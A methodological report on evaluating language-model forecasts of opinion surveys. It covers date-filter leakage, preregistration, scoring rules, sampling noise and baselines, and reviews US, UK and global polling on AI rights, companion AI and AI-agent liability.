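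Search is a much bigger problem for forecasts made after the survey. Researchers sometimes let a model search only pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested this method on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Google's date filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55% of a similar set. Leaked information made the forecasts much more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25. Forecasts scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.10 with pages that gave strong or direct clues to the answer.

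Searches restricted by date can still reveal later information, partly because pages change after their publication date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found an article dated January 2024 that contained news of the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also reveal later events. A search for "October 7" restricted to dates before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the attack on Israel that linked the date to the conflict did not happen until 2023.

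### Depositing the forecasts and surveying people

Researchers deposit the plan and the forecasts with a registry such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which records when they were submitted. They should include both the forecast numbers and the instructions for producing them, since a developer may change a model without changing its name. Vaccaro also recommends saving every input and output.

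Registration is less useful for studies that involve only language models, because researchers can run the whole study before registering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a method and then running it on the next suitable model to be released. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where the true effect was zero. A combination that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next about 73% of the time.

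A forecast of a future survey doesn't need to wait for the next model, because the human answers don't exist yet. For an old survey, waiting would guard against a tuned prompt but not against contamination, since the new model may have seen the answers in training. Thomas and colleagues' template is useful in either case. It requires researchers to define an invalid reply, say how they will handle one, and state how many they will accept before abandoning the model.

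The survey needs a closing rule too, either a target number of respondents or an end date. Otherwise a researcher watching the results arrive could stop when they happen to match the forecast. The plan should also include the method for weighting respondents so that the sample resembles the population.

### Scores for one question

Suppose a survey asks who should cover the loss when a person's AI agent hires a second agent that overspends. The table shows an invented result from 1,000 people and three invented forecasts, in percent.

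| | Owner | Second agent's company | First agent's company | Not sure | Total variation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 | | |
| Forecast A | 30 | 45 | 5 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Forecast B | 50 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Forecast C | 35 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute errors:

TV = ½ Σ |cₖ − xₖ|

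Here cₖ is the forecast share for option k and xₖ is that option's share in the survey. Forecast A is ten percentage points too low on the owner and ten too high on the second agent's company, so its distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. One respondent in ten would have to change their answer for the forecast to be correct.

*Squared error* adds up the squares of the same errors:

SE = Σ (cₖ − xₖ)²

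The squared error for forecast A is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.020. Forecast C has the same total variation but half the squared error, because its errors are spread over four options and squaring penalizes large errors more.

Neither score measures whether a forecast gets the most common answer right. Forecast A wrongly puts the second agent's company first and forecast B correctly puts the owner first, yet their scores are identical. Both scores also ignore the order of the options. This doesn't matter for the liability question, but on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", confusing neighboring answers is a smaller mistake than confusing the two ends. Gong and colleagues therefore used *earth mover's distance*, which multiplies each misplaced share by how far along the scale it has to move. They also scored the average answer and the spread separately, because a single distance does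 not show whether simulated respondents agree with one another too much.

### Scores across questions and groups

*Rank correlation* measures whether a forecaster puts questions in the right order, for example from the least to the most popular proposal. With Q questions and no ties, Spearman's version is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (Q(Q² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a question's forecast rank and its real rank. This score is enough for a designer choosing which questions to keep, but it doesn't measure how close the forecast percentages are to the real ones, so a forecaster who overestimates support for every proposal by 20 points can still score 1.

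A *signed group difference* is one group's share minus another's, with the plus or minus sign kept. Suppose a forecaster predicts that 50% of Gen Z and 30% of Boomers will hold the owner responsible, and the survey finds 35% and 15%. The predicted and actual differences are both 20 points, so the forecast is perfect on this score even though each predicted share is 15 points too high. Bafna and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations so they can compare questions with different answer scales, then compute a rank correlation across questions.

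That correlation can be high even if the forecaster knows only which group will score higher on each question. For differences between Black and White residents, it was 0.68 with the signs kept and −0.05 when Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the gap alone. The simulated respondents mostly got the direction right but didn't help predict which questions would have the largest gaps.

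*Coverage* is the fraction of a forecaster's stated ranges, such as "between 30% and 50%, with 90% confidence", that contain the real answer. For 90% ranges, it should be close to 90%. A forecaster can get full coverage by always saying "between 0% and 100%", so the average width should be reported alongside coverage. Ranges with the right coverage may be very wide. Bang and colleagues calculated 95% ranges by treating each forecast by Fable 5.2 as if it were a poll of 23 random people. These ranges contained 96% of the published shares, but the range for a forecast of 40% runs from about 20% to 60%.

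### Sampling error and the noise ceiling

Researchers can calculate how much of a forecast's measured error to expect from sampling alone. If the true shares in the population are θₖ and the survey is a simple random sample of n people, the expected squared error of the survey itself is:

V / n, where V = 1 − Σ θₖ²

V measures how divided people are. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and largest when the answers split evenly. The true shares are unknown, so researchers use the survey's. For the liability question:

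V = 1 − (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.05² + 0.20²) = 0.675

With 1,000 respondents, V/n is about 0.0007. A forecast made before the survey cannot depend on who happens to be in the sample, so on average its measured squared error is its true squared error plus V/n. Subtracting V/n corrects for this, so the corrected error for forecast A is 0.020 − 0.0007, or about 0.0193.

The correction is tiny here but can be large for groups with few respondents. If the same percentages came from 50 people, V/n would be 0.0135, so sampling alone would typically produce an error about two-thirds as large as forecast A's measured error. Sampling error also inflates total variation. A perfect forecast of the liability question would typically show a distance of about 0.02 with 1,000 respondents and 0.09 with 50, which is close to forecast A's 0.10.

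Most real surveys are also less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. Statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size, n, by a *design effect*, d. With a design effect of 2, a survey of 1,000 people is as precise as a simple random sample of 500.

For rank correlations, researchers can estimate the noise ceiling using *split halves*. They divide the respondents at random into two halves, rank the questions separately in each, and correlate the two rankings. Bafna and colleagues did this 1,000 times. The correlation was 0.98 when they ranked questions by average answer, but 0.55 when they ranked them by the difference between full-time workers and the unemployed, who were a very small group.

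The maximum expected score for a forecast is higher than the correlation between halves of the survey, because each half is noisier than the full survey and a forecast contains no sampling noise. If the halves correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full survey as 2r/(1 + r), and the square root of that is the expected score of a perfect forecast. For r = 0.55 this gives about 0.84, although both steps are only approximate for rank correlations. GPT-4.1 scored 0.57 on this comparison, which leaves considerable room for improvement even though it slightly exceeds the correlation between halves.

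### Worth in respondents

Few people have a feeling for whether a squared error of 0.0193 is good. Bang and colleagues translate it into a number of people. A random sample of r people has an expected squared error of V/r. Setting this equal to the forecaster's mean squared error, G, and solving for r gives the forecaster's *worth in respondents*:

r = V / G

Forecast A's error on the liability question would give 0.675 / 0.0193, or about 35, which means that asking 35 random people would typically produce an error of the same size. Researchers can also use this number to decide how much weight to give a forecast when they combine it with interviews.

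But the worth of 35 comes from one forecast, which may have been lucky or unlucky. If forecast A had been 39/36/5/20, its squared error would have been 0.0002, less than the expected sampling error, so the corrected error would have been negative and the worth meaningless. If it had been 20/55/5/20, the worth would have been between 8 and 9. Bang and colleagues therefore average V and G over many questions before dividing.

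Their results for Fable 5.2 show how misleading a single question can be. The model's worth over all 961 questions was 23. When worth was calculated for each question separately, it was below 22 for a quarter of the questions, above 59 for half and above 179 for a quarter. A single question chosen at random would usually have made the model look better than it was, because the worst tenth of the questions accounted for about half of its total squared error. For the same reason, a high overall worth doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any one question.

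### Baselines a forecast must beat

A forecaster's score means little until there is something simple to compare it with. On the liability question, a forecast of 25% for every option would have a squared error of 0.075, nearly four times forecast A's. Bang and colleagues measured the worth in respondents of three baselines that need no model:

| Baseline | 961 older survey questions | 250 new poll questions |
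|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4 | 5 |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 | 13 (available for 101) |
| Real answer from another country or population | 10 | 17 (available for 24) |

Another baseline for group forecasts is to use the overall result for every group. Across the twenty groups in a weekly US poll, this was as accurate as surveying 15 members of the group. For men and women it was as accurate as surveying 179, because their answers are usually close to the average, while the best model without access to any real results matched a sample of only 34. A forecast for women can therefore look accurate and still be worse than one that ignores gender. Nobody has the real overall result before the survey, so a fair registered test uses the forecaster's own overall forecast for every group as the baseline. Separate group forecasts add something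 only if they are more accurate than that baseline.

Most of these comparisons are unavailable for new issues. Nobody in another country has answered the question about the second agent, and probably no earlier question had the same four options. The remaining comparisons are a forecast that gives every option an equal share, which is easy to beat, and forecasts made by people. These people should get the same wording, options and group definitions as the model, and should also submit their forecasts before the fieldwork. Researchers also need to say whether the model has to beat a typical person's forecast or the average of many people's forecasts. The average is usually harder to beat because individual errors partly cancel out.

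### Why the number of questions matters most

Testing a forecaster on one liability question with 10,000 respondents would measure the accuracy of that forecast very precisely, but would give little evidence of how the forecaster would do on other questions. Only more questions can reduce that uncertainty. Adding respondents hardly helps, because with 1,000 respondents, sampling already accounts for only about 3% of forecast A's squared error.

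The Baltimore survey measured the ranking of questions by average answer with almost no noise, but the 95% interval around GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.71 still ran from 0.34 to 0.90 because there were only 22 questions. Bafna and colleagues calculated this interval by *bootstrapping*. They drew 22 questions at random from the set, with repeats allowed, recomputed the correlation, and repeated this 10,000 times. For the ranking by how much answers varied, removing any one of three particular questions would have switched the verdict between pass and fail.

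Closely related questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Four of the 22 questions were about opening windows, and a model whose estimate of how often people open them is wrong may well miss on all four. Similarly, ten versions of a question about companion AI are closer to one test than to ten. *A validity-guided workflow* advises researchers to base the sample size on the number of independent units. For their new polls, Bang and colleagues resampled whole poll releases instead of individual questions.

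One inexpensive remedy is to give each respondent a random part of a longer questionnaire. With the same 1,000 people and the same number of answers from each, researchers could ask 60 questions, each of about 333 people, instead of asking everyone the same 20. Sampling error on a question like the one on liability would rise from 0.0007 to 0.002, still only a tenth of forecast A's error. This works less well for small groups and for paired questions that differ in one feature, because the number of respondents is often the limit there.

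### Reporting deviations

Studies rarely follow their registered plans completely. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways for a language model to look things up, reports that one of its runs began 77 minutes before the registration took effect. The paper acknowledges that this weakens its claim, since someone could have seen the output before the plan was final.

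Bafna and colleagues report four deviations from their registered plan. The survey left out a question needed for one of the five group comparisons, and only people with jobs got the question about days worked. The plan also listed one yes-or-no question with its codes reversed. The most serious was a bug in the parsing code that threw away valid simulated answers to four questions.

They corrected the bug using the stored answers, without generating new ones or using any of the 2026 responses, and published the results with and without the correction. The correction raised the correlation for average answers from 0.62 to 0.71 and lowered the correlation for differences between conservatives and liberals from 0.36 to 0.08. The only verdict that changed was for the comparison of full-time workers with the unemployed, which fails with the forecasts as registered and passes with the corrected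 ones.

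## What surveys have found on AI rights, companion AI and agent liability

Anyone planning a registered test on AI ethics first has to find out what pollsters have already asked. Of the three subjects, AI rights seem to have the longest polling history and liability for AI agents the shortest.

### AI rights and welfare

Since 2021 the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) has asked Americans about AI systems that are *sentient*, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports the fifth wave, a survey of 1,344 adults in November 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, so it has a stake in the subject, though it registers its studies in advance and shares its data. The earlier waves, in late 2021,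 spring 2023, late 2024 and November 2025, each had 1,099 to 1,232 respondents. Each wave asks a new sample the same 86 questions, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Many of the items are statements that people agree or disagree with, such as "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots ...". *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) adds several results that are not in the institute's announcement. The table shows the percentage who agreed or, in the last row, answered "yes".

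| Item | Earlier waves | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the development of sentient AI | 58 (2021), 62 (2023), 66 (2024) | 69 |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75 (2021), 71 (2023) | 64 |
| Develop welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59 (2021) | 51 |
| Grant legal rights | 38 (2023) | 31 |
| AI may be harmful | 69 (2021) | 82 |
| Some existing AIs are sentient | 18 (2021), 17 (2024) | 17 |

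About twice as many people accept the statement about respecting sentient AIs as accept the one about giving them legal rights. Both concern how to treat sentient AIs, so a nearest-question baseline could easily pair them. Using the respect result to forecast support for legal rights would overestimate it by 33 points. In the same survey wave, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans and 37% wanted to include it in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count.

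News reports are a poor source for the exact wording of survey questions. Gault reported that 82% of respondents believed sentient machines "will be harmful", but the statements about harm in the AIMS questionnaires use "may", which makes them much easier to agree with.

A second American survey shows how much depends on what kind of AI people have in mind. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 765 members of the public whether they agreed with protecting the welfare of various groups, where welfare covered "rights, interests, and/or well-being". One group was AI systems with subjective experience and another was AI systems without it. The answers, in percent, were:

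| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without subjective experience | 31.2 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| AI with subjective experience | 17.5 | 14.4 | 20.1 | 26.9 | 16.0 | 5.1 |

This is a ready-made pair of questions that differ in one morally relevant feature, whether the AI has subjective experience. Agreement roughly doubles, from 22% to 43%, when it does, but about a third of people are still opposed. For humans, 96% agreed. A forecast that copied the answers from one version to the other would have a total variation distance of 0.22 from the actual answers.

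The polling firm Verasight asked about legal rights for AI in September 2025, but its report, *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, covers only 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Asked to choose the statement closest to their view, 38% chose limited rights for some very advanced AIs, 34% chose no rights for any AI, and 8% chose rights similar to those of humans, while 20% were not sure. In total, 46% favored some rights, well above the 31% in AIMS. The surveys differ in population, date and wording, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the moderate option Verasight offered.

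Whether AI systems should have legal rights is therefore no longer a new question in the United States. AIMS questionnaires have covered bans on sentient AI, welfare standards, and whether it is wrong to torture an AI or reprogram it without its consent, so those questions aren't new either. Narrower questions may still be new, such as whether an AI system could keep money it earns, who could sue on its behalf, and whether a developer that retires a model must keep a copy. A researcher would need to search the full questionnaires before calling any of these new, because short summaries of an 86-question survey leave out most of the items.

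### Companion AI

Surveys on companion AI mostly ask what people do, and less often what they find acceptable. The largest is Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), with 5,119 US adults interviewed from 17 to 23 February 2026. Among chatbot users, 8% said they ever use chatbots "for companionship" and 20% "for emotional support or advice". About half of adults don't use chatbots, so the figures for all adults are 4% and 10%.

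Pew also asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt "your relationships with other people"; 72% said neither, 13% reported some help and 15% some harm. In an Elon University poll three months later, 69% of US adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, 33% "a lot" and 36% "somewhat" (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). The results are compatible, because Pew asked about respondents' own lives now and Elon asked about everybody's future, but neither is a good basis for predicting the other. Someone forecasting a new question about companions has to decide which of the two it resembles, and that choice could change the forecast by 50 points.

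Elon University also ran a survey only of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that YouGov interviewed 1,000 of them from 18 to 22 May 2026. The margin of error after weighting was 3.68 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 710 people. The survey could serve as ground truth for what companion users think. An ordinary poll of 1,000 adults would include only about 40 of them if Pew's 4% is right.

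The main source on acceptability is the Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes six rounds in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that nearly one in five participants find it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI, and that more than one in ten would consider one themselves if AI became advanced enough.

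These answers differ somewhat from ordinary poll answers because the organizers want participants to give considered judgments, after weighing trade-offs and hearing disagreement. Someone who forecasts from ordinary polls predicts what people say without that preparation. If discussion changes many minds, even an accurate forecast of people's initial answers will be wrong about the answers they give afterward.

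Pollsters have already asked about the acceptability of AI romance, the use of chatbots for support, and the expected effect on human relationships. Friendship with an AI is similar enough that a forecaster could start from those results. Questions about duties within the relationship look newer, such as whether a company may shut down a companion that thousands of people are attached to, or whether a companion should tell parents what a teenager has confided to it.

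### Groups that use companions and groups that approve of them

British data suggest that the people who use companion AI most are not the ones who approve of AI most. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had used an AI companion at least once. Among people who used chatbots weekly, 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support and 14% for role-play.

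The odds of seeking emotional support fell by about 26% with each additional decade of age. But older people were slightly more positive about language models overall, by 1.65 points per decade on a scale from 0 to 100, after adjustment for how often people used them. Men had lower odds than women of seeking support, higher odds of role-play, and a more favorable view of the technology. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes younger adults, too, as deeply skeptical of AI. So, at least for age groups, how much a group uses companions doesn't reliably predict whether it will find them acceptable.

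### Differences between countries

Enock and Margetts's figures, multiplied together, imply that about 21% of their British sample rely on chatbots for emotional support, compared with 10% of US adults in Pew's survey. Differences in method may explain much of that gap. The British question also covered help with important decisions, and the sample came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies. Nearly 93% of that sample had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. They warn that their usage rates are probably too high for the country as a whole.

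The Global Dialogues put the same questions to people in many countries at once, so the wording differs only through translation. According to Agnew, one of the sharpest divides was over whether AI had ever seemed conscious, an idea that people in Arabic-speaking regions rejected and people in Southern Europe were open to. The post gives no percentages for either region. The round had 1,023 answers from some 70 countries, an average of about 15 per country, and a percentage based on 15 people has a margin of error of about 25 points. A forecaster could reasonably try to predict differences between large regions from such a round, but hardly between countries.

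### Who answers for an AI agent

Public polling on agent liability is mostly about shopping. YouGov's survey with Visa and Riskified's survey both covered unwanted purchases, and respondents in both assigned the largest share of responsibility to AI companies. Visa handles payments and Riskified sells fraud prevention, so they had an obvious reason to ask about purchases but less reason to ask about an agent that leaks a medical record or signs a bad lease.

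Even for shopping, the two surveys leave important questions unanswered. YouGov asked only people likely to use a shopping agent. A forecast for the whole public also has to include people who would never use one, and they might put more blame on owners for choosing to use an agent, or on the companies. Riskified's respondents could choose the retailer or brand, so anyone using their answers to forecast a question without that option has to guess what the people who chose it would pick instead.

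Deciding who is responsible is also different from deciding who should pay. A respondent may mainly blame an owner for giving careless instructions but still want the AI company to cover the loss because it can insure against such mistakes. Another may blame nobody and want the bank to pay. Answers about responsibility are therefore only a rough starting point for predicting who people think should pay. Neither survey let people divide the cost between several parties.

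Most respondents probably have no clear picture of an AI agent. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than half a percent named agents. People will take their idea of an agent from the question. Describing it as "a program that carries out your instructions" encourages them to blame the owner, while describing it as "a program that makes its own decisions" encourages them to blame the company. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes Sentience Institute experiments on the idea that people react differently to AI that acts autonomously and AI that shows emotion. If so, answers about companions will not predict answers about agents well, even when both questions say "AI".

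Unwanted purchases by AI agents are no longer a new case. Cases that may still be new include an agent hiring another agent, two agents agreeing to a contract that neither owner wanted, and an agent harming a stranger while doing exactly what its owner asked. The Global Dialogues found broad support for guardrails around personal agents, but people can favor guardrails without a view on who should pay when the guardrails fail.

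A researcher could find out what drives the answers by running a *vignette experiment*, which applies paired questions to short stories. For example, the agent could overspend in every version of a story, with the owner ignoring a warning in half of them.

### How much the wording changes the answer

In 2023 the Sentience Institute ran a supplement to its AIMS survey, and comparing the two gives a rare measurement of how context affects answers. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that 1,099 adults answered the supplement between May and July. The main survey framed AI as a moral subject, while the supplement framed it as a risk and asked about AI safety before moral treatment, to keep the moral questions from affecting the other answers. Both included the statement about a global ban on developing sentience, and support was 62% in the main survey and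 69% in the supplement.

Chance alone would rarely produce a seven-point difference between samples of this size. The supplement also started about a month later, so news may account for part of the difference. Still, it is nearly as large as the eight-point change in the main survey between 2021 and 2024. To predict the answers, a forecaster therefore needs the whole questionnaire, including question order and any introduction, rather than the text of a single item.

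The answer format also matters because some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. AIMS asks people to agree or disagree, so this tendency could inflate support for both a ban and legal rights. The Elon University poll avoided the problem on one question by offering two opposite statements. 64% thought that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose, and 36% thought that it would help people find greater purpose. However, this format forced people with no opinion to pick a side. None of these surveys tested the same AI question in both formats, so the size of the effect on this subject is unknown.

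Surveys also differ in how they count people without an opinion. AIMS adds up "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree" and divides by the number of respondents who didn't choose "no opinion". If 15% of respondents had no opinion on legal rights, a reported 31% in favor would mean 26% of all respondents. For its question about whether sentient AIs already exist, AIMS includes "not sure" answers in the total, so two percentages from the same survey can have different denominators.

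*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports full distributions, which show how much the level of agreement depends on which answers are counted. Of all respondents, 43% agreed with protecting the welfare of AI with subjective experience. Leaving out "don't know" raises the figure to 45%, and also leaving out the middle option raises it to 57%, a majority. Forecasters should state which of these figures they are predicting when they register a forecast, and it is safer to forecast every option separately.

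Answers to questions that combine two ideas are also easy to misread. In the Global Dialogues, 36.3% of participants said they had experienced a moment when AI seemed "genuinely conscious or understanding", while only 17% of Americans in AIMS think that any current AI is sentient. Differences between countries may explain part of the gap, but a person can easily feel that a chatbot understood a request without believing that it is conscious.

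Where researchers have varied definitions, as in the question about subjective experience, the answers have measurably changed. The 2023 supplement also dropped the word "sentient" from several AIMS items to test the effect, but left the comparison for later research. It deliberately gave no definition of "superintelligence" or "human-level AI", to capture people's reactions to the words themselves. This suits a study of reactions but makes the answers harder to forecast, because respondents may have different things in mind.

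### Opinions that people form on the spot

Many respondents had probably never thought about these issues before the interview. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 38% were not sure whether sentient AIs exist and 40% were not sure whether they are possible. About half reported none of the listed experiences with AI or robots, such as having a conversation with one.

A group's answers can be predictable despite such uncertainty. If people improvise in similar ways each time, the totals can stay the same while individuals change their minds. The share of Americans who think that some AIs are sentient was 18% in 2021 and 17% in both 2024 and 2026, although chatbots went from little known to widely used every day over that period. Answers to Pew's questions about trust were similarly stable. In August 2024 and February 2026, Pew asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively,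 and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Using the 2024 answers to forecast those from 2026 would have given total variation distances of 0.055 and 0.025. By comparison, GPT-4o's direct estimates of Pew results were off by 0.22 on average in the test by Jang and colleagues.

Copying an earlier survey result works less well as a forecast when the question changes slightly. In one Global Dialogues result, 37% of people said AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In another, from the project's review of 2025, the figure was 58% for *local elected* representatives. The gap might come from the word "local", from different participants or from the discussion before the question. Whatever the cause, the earlier result would have been a poor forecast of the later one.

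Researchers would have to interview the same people twice to find out how firmly they hold their views. AIMS can't show this because it recruits a new sample for each wave. The Collective Intelligence Project said it would add panels of repeat participants in 2026. Repeat interviews would matter most for simulated respondents modeled on particular people. If a person gives different answers to the same question a month apart, even a perfect simulation of that person will be wrong some of the time.

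### The same survey with a different sample

In late 2024 the Sentience Institute ran its AIMS survey twice, once with its usual sample of 1,099 people and once with 1,510 people from Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the results differed by more than chance would explain on 82% of the items. The usual sample came from Ipsos and other commercial panels and resembled the US population in age, sex, region, race, education and income. For the Prolific sample, the researchers chose the platform's "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for fewer traits.

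With samples this large, a difference of about four percentage points is enough to rule out chance, so some of those differences were small. Others were not:

| | Usual AIMS sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe that sentient AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
| Believe that they do not | 45% | 64% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
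| Average score for moral concern about AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Average score for perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 |

Prolific respondents showed less moral concern for AI and were also less worried about it. In the 2023 supplement, individuals who saw more risk tended to show less moral concern, so a forecaster who knew only that pattern would have expected a group with low moral concern to be more worried than average.

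The Prolific sample was also more educated, more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI. Giving more weight to the kinds of people it lacked would do little to correct its results. Pauketat and colleagues estimated that matching the samples on traits such as age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI would shrink the gap in moral concern by only 4.3%, and would widen the gap in the tendency to see a mind in AI by 44%. The second gap would widen because people with more exposure to AI generally see more mind in it, and Prolific had more such people but a lower average. People who take studies on Prolific therefore differ from everyone else in some way that the survey did not measure.

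For a forecasting test, the choice of sample can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a forecaster predicts 66% support for the ban, which is exactly right for the usual sample, but a researcher scores the forecast against a Prolific sample. On Bang and colleagues' scale, the forecast would be equivalent to only about 30 respondents. The usual sample is also imperfect, since it too comes from online panels. A registered plan should name the panel as well as the population, and forecasters who know the answers will come from Prolific should be free to predict what Prolific users will say.

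### Change between the forecast and the survey

Over five years, the share of AIMS respondents who think sentient AIs deserve respect fell 11 points, and the share who see AI as harmful rose 13 points. Spread evenly, each change is about 0.2 points a month. That would add almost no error to a forecast deposited a month before the fieldwork, and two or three points to one deposited a year before.

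But opinion did not always move steadily or in one direction. The share of people who saw AI as having feelings and emotions rose between 2021 and 2023, as ChatGPT and its competitors appeared. By 2026 it had fallen back to its 2021 level, so a forecaster who extended the earlier rise would have predicted the wrong direction. For the ban on sentient AI, a straight line through the 2021, 2023 and 2024 results gives about 71% support in November 2026, close to the actual 69%. Repeating the 2024 result would have missed by only three points, so the trend added little to the forecast.

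People's use of AI changes faster than their opinions of it. In August 2024, 33% of US adults told Pew they had *ever used* a chatbot such as ChatGPT. In February 2026, 49% said they *do* use one, an increase of 16 points, or nearly one a month. The real increase must be larger, because the older wording also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and stopped. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose about as fast after the release of ChatGPT, from 26% in December 2022 to 33% the following summer. Forecasts of how many people use companion AI will therefore go out of date sooner than forecasts of how many approve of it.

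A sudden event could move opinion on an unfamiliar subject by more than these averages suggest. Survey waves a year or more apart cannot show how large such a jump would be or how long it would last. Researchers can check for one by repeating a few old questions in the new survey. If support for a ban on sentient AI is still 69%, a large error on a new question about AI rights is probably the forecaster's fault. Something has changed since the forecast if support is now 80%, and the researchers can report that change alongside the forecaster's score.

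## How well people forecast the first national survey on AI sentience

The first AIMS wave, in 2021, also tested how well people can forecast opinion on a subject pollsters have rarely asked about. The Sentience Institute's researchers registered their predictions before the survey began. A few months later, users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, predicted five of the results before the institute published them. Both groups underestimated how much moral concern the public would express for AI.

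According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the AIMS series produced the first nationally representative survey data on sentient AI. But *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand in which only a minority favored any legal rights for robots. A forecaster could have guessed from those surveys that most Americans would oppose legal rights, but not whether 15% or 40% would support them.

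### The researchers' predictions

The polling company Ipsos recruited 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021. After weighting, the sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 942 people (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*).

Testing predictions was one of the survey's five stated goals. If the public opposed AI rights much more than expected, the researchers might put more work into finding out why. They registered the project in October 2021 and gave their predictions as 80% credible intervals, ranges that should each have an 80% chance of containing the result.

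The results fell inside those ranges for 53 of 77 items, or 69%. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained the results for about 62 items, with perhaps eight misses in each direction. The researchers overestimated 6 items and underestimated 18, so their ranges were too low as well as too narrow.

Many of the survey items were closely related, so the 18 underestimates are not independent mistakes. Eleven items asked how much moral concern people should show for different kinds of AI, from cleaning robots to exact digital copies of human brains. Another eleven asked how connected such systems are to humans. One wrong assumption about moral concern could have caused several of the underestimates. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that the team underestimated moral concern but not how threatened people felt by AI.

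The registered plan also left open whether "somewhat agree" counted as agreement. Of the four researchers who made predictions, two counted it along with "agree" and "strongly agree", and two left it out. Pauketat and colleagues counted it in the results and compared them only with the predictions of the two researchers who had done the same. The other two sets of predictions are available in the registration.

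### The Metaculus forecasts

The survey had ended by 31 December 2021. Metaculus opened its five questions on 28 February 2022 and closed them on 13 March, and the institute published the data on 23 March. The forecasters therefore could not see the results, but they made their forecasts after the survey had ended, so this was not a registered prospective test.

The survey results in the table are from Pauketat (2022), *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. The "middle 50%" is the range that contains the middle half of the combined forecast's probability. The first row shows the percentage of respondents who answered "yes", and the other rows show the percentage who agreed.

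| Item | Forecasters | Median forecast | Middle 50% | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could ever be sentient | 47 | 38.6 | 27 to 51 | 34.8 |
| Ban the development of sentient AI | 35 | 24.4 | 13 to 38 | 57.7 |
| Grant legal rights to sentient AI | 30 | 14.8 | 8.1 to 25 | 37.2 |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues | 37 | 3.7 | 1.5 to 6.7 | 30.3 |
| AI may be harmful to future generations | 31 | 65.7 | 53 to 78 | 69.2 |

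The mean absolute error was about 18 percentage points. Three of the five results fell outside the middle 50%, where a well-calibrated forecaster would expect two or three, but they fell far outside it. The result for AI welfare was more than four times the upper end of the range.

Assigning an equal share to every answer option would have been more accurate than the Metaculus medians, with a mean error of about 12 points. The prediction would have been 33% for the first question, which offered "yes", "no" and "not sure", and 50% for each of the others, where three of the six answers counted as agreement. The Metaculus medians were about as accurate as a survey of five randomly chosen people.

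Combining the forecasts did help. On the page for the ban, Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed with...* (2022), the combined forecast has a peer score of 53.5, which means it beat the typical individual. Its baseline score is −37.8, which means it did worse than a forecast that treats every percentage as equally likely. The page on legal rights has similar scores, 55.6 and −20.5. A second version of the combined forecast, which Metaculus weights by its own formula, had a slightly larger mean error over the five questions.

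The forecasters were much better at ranking the statements than at estimating support for them. They put the four agree/disagree statements in the right order of support, with AI welfare at the bottom and harm to future generations at the top.

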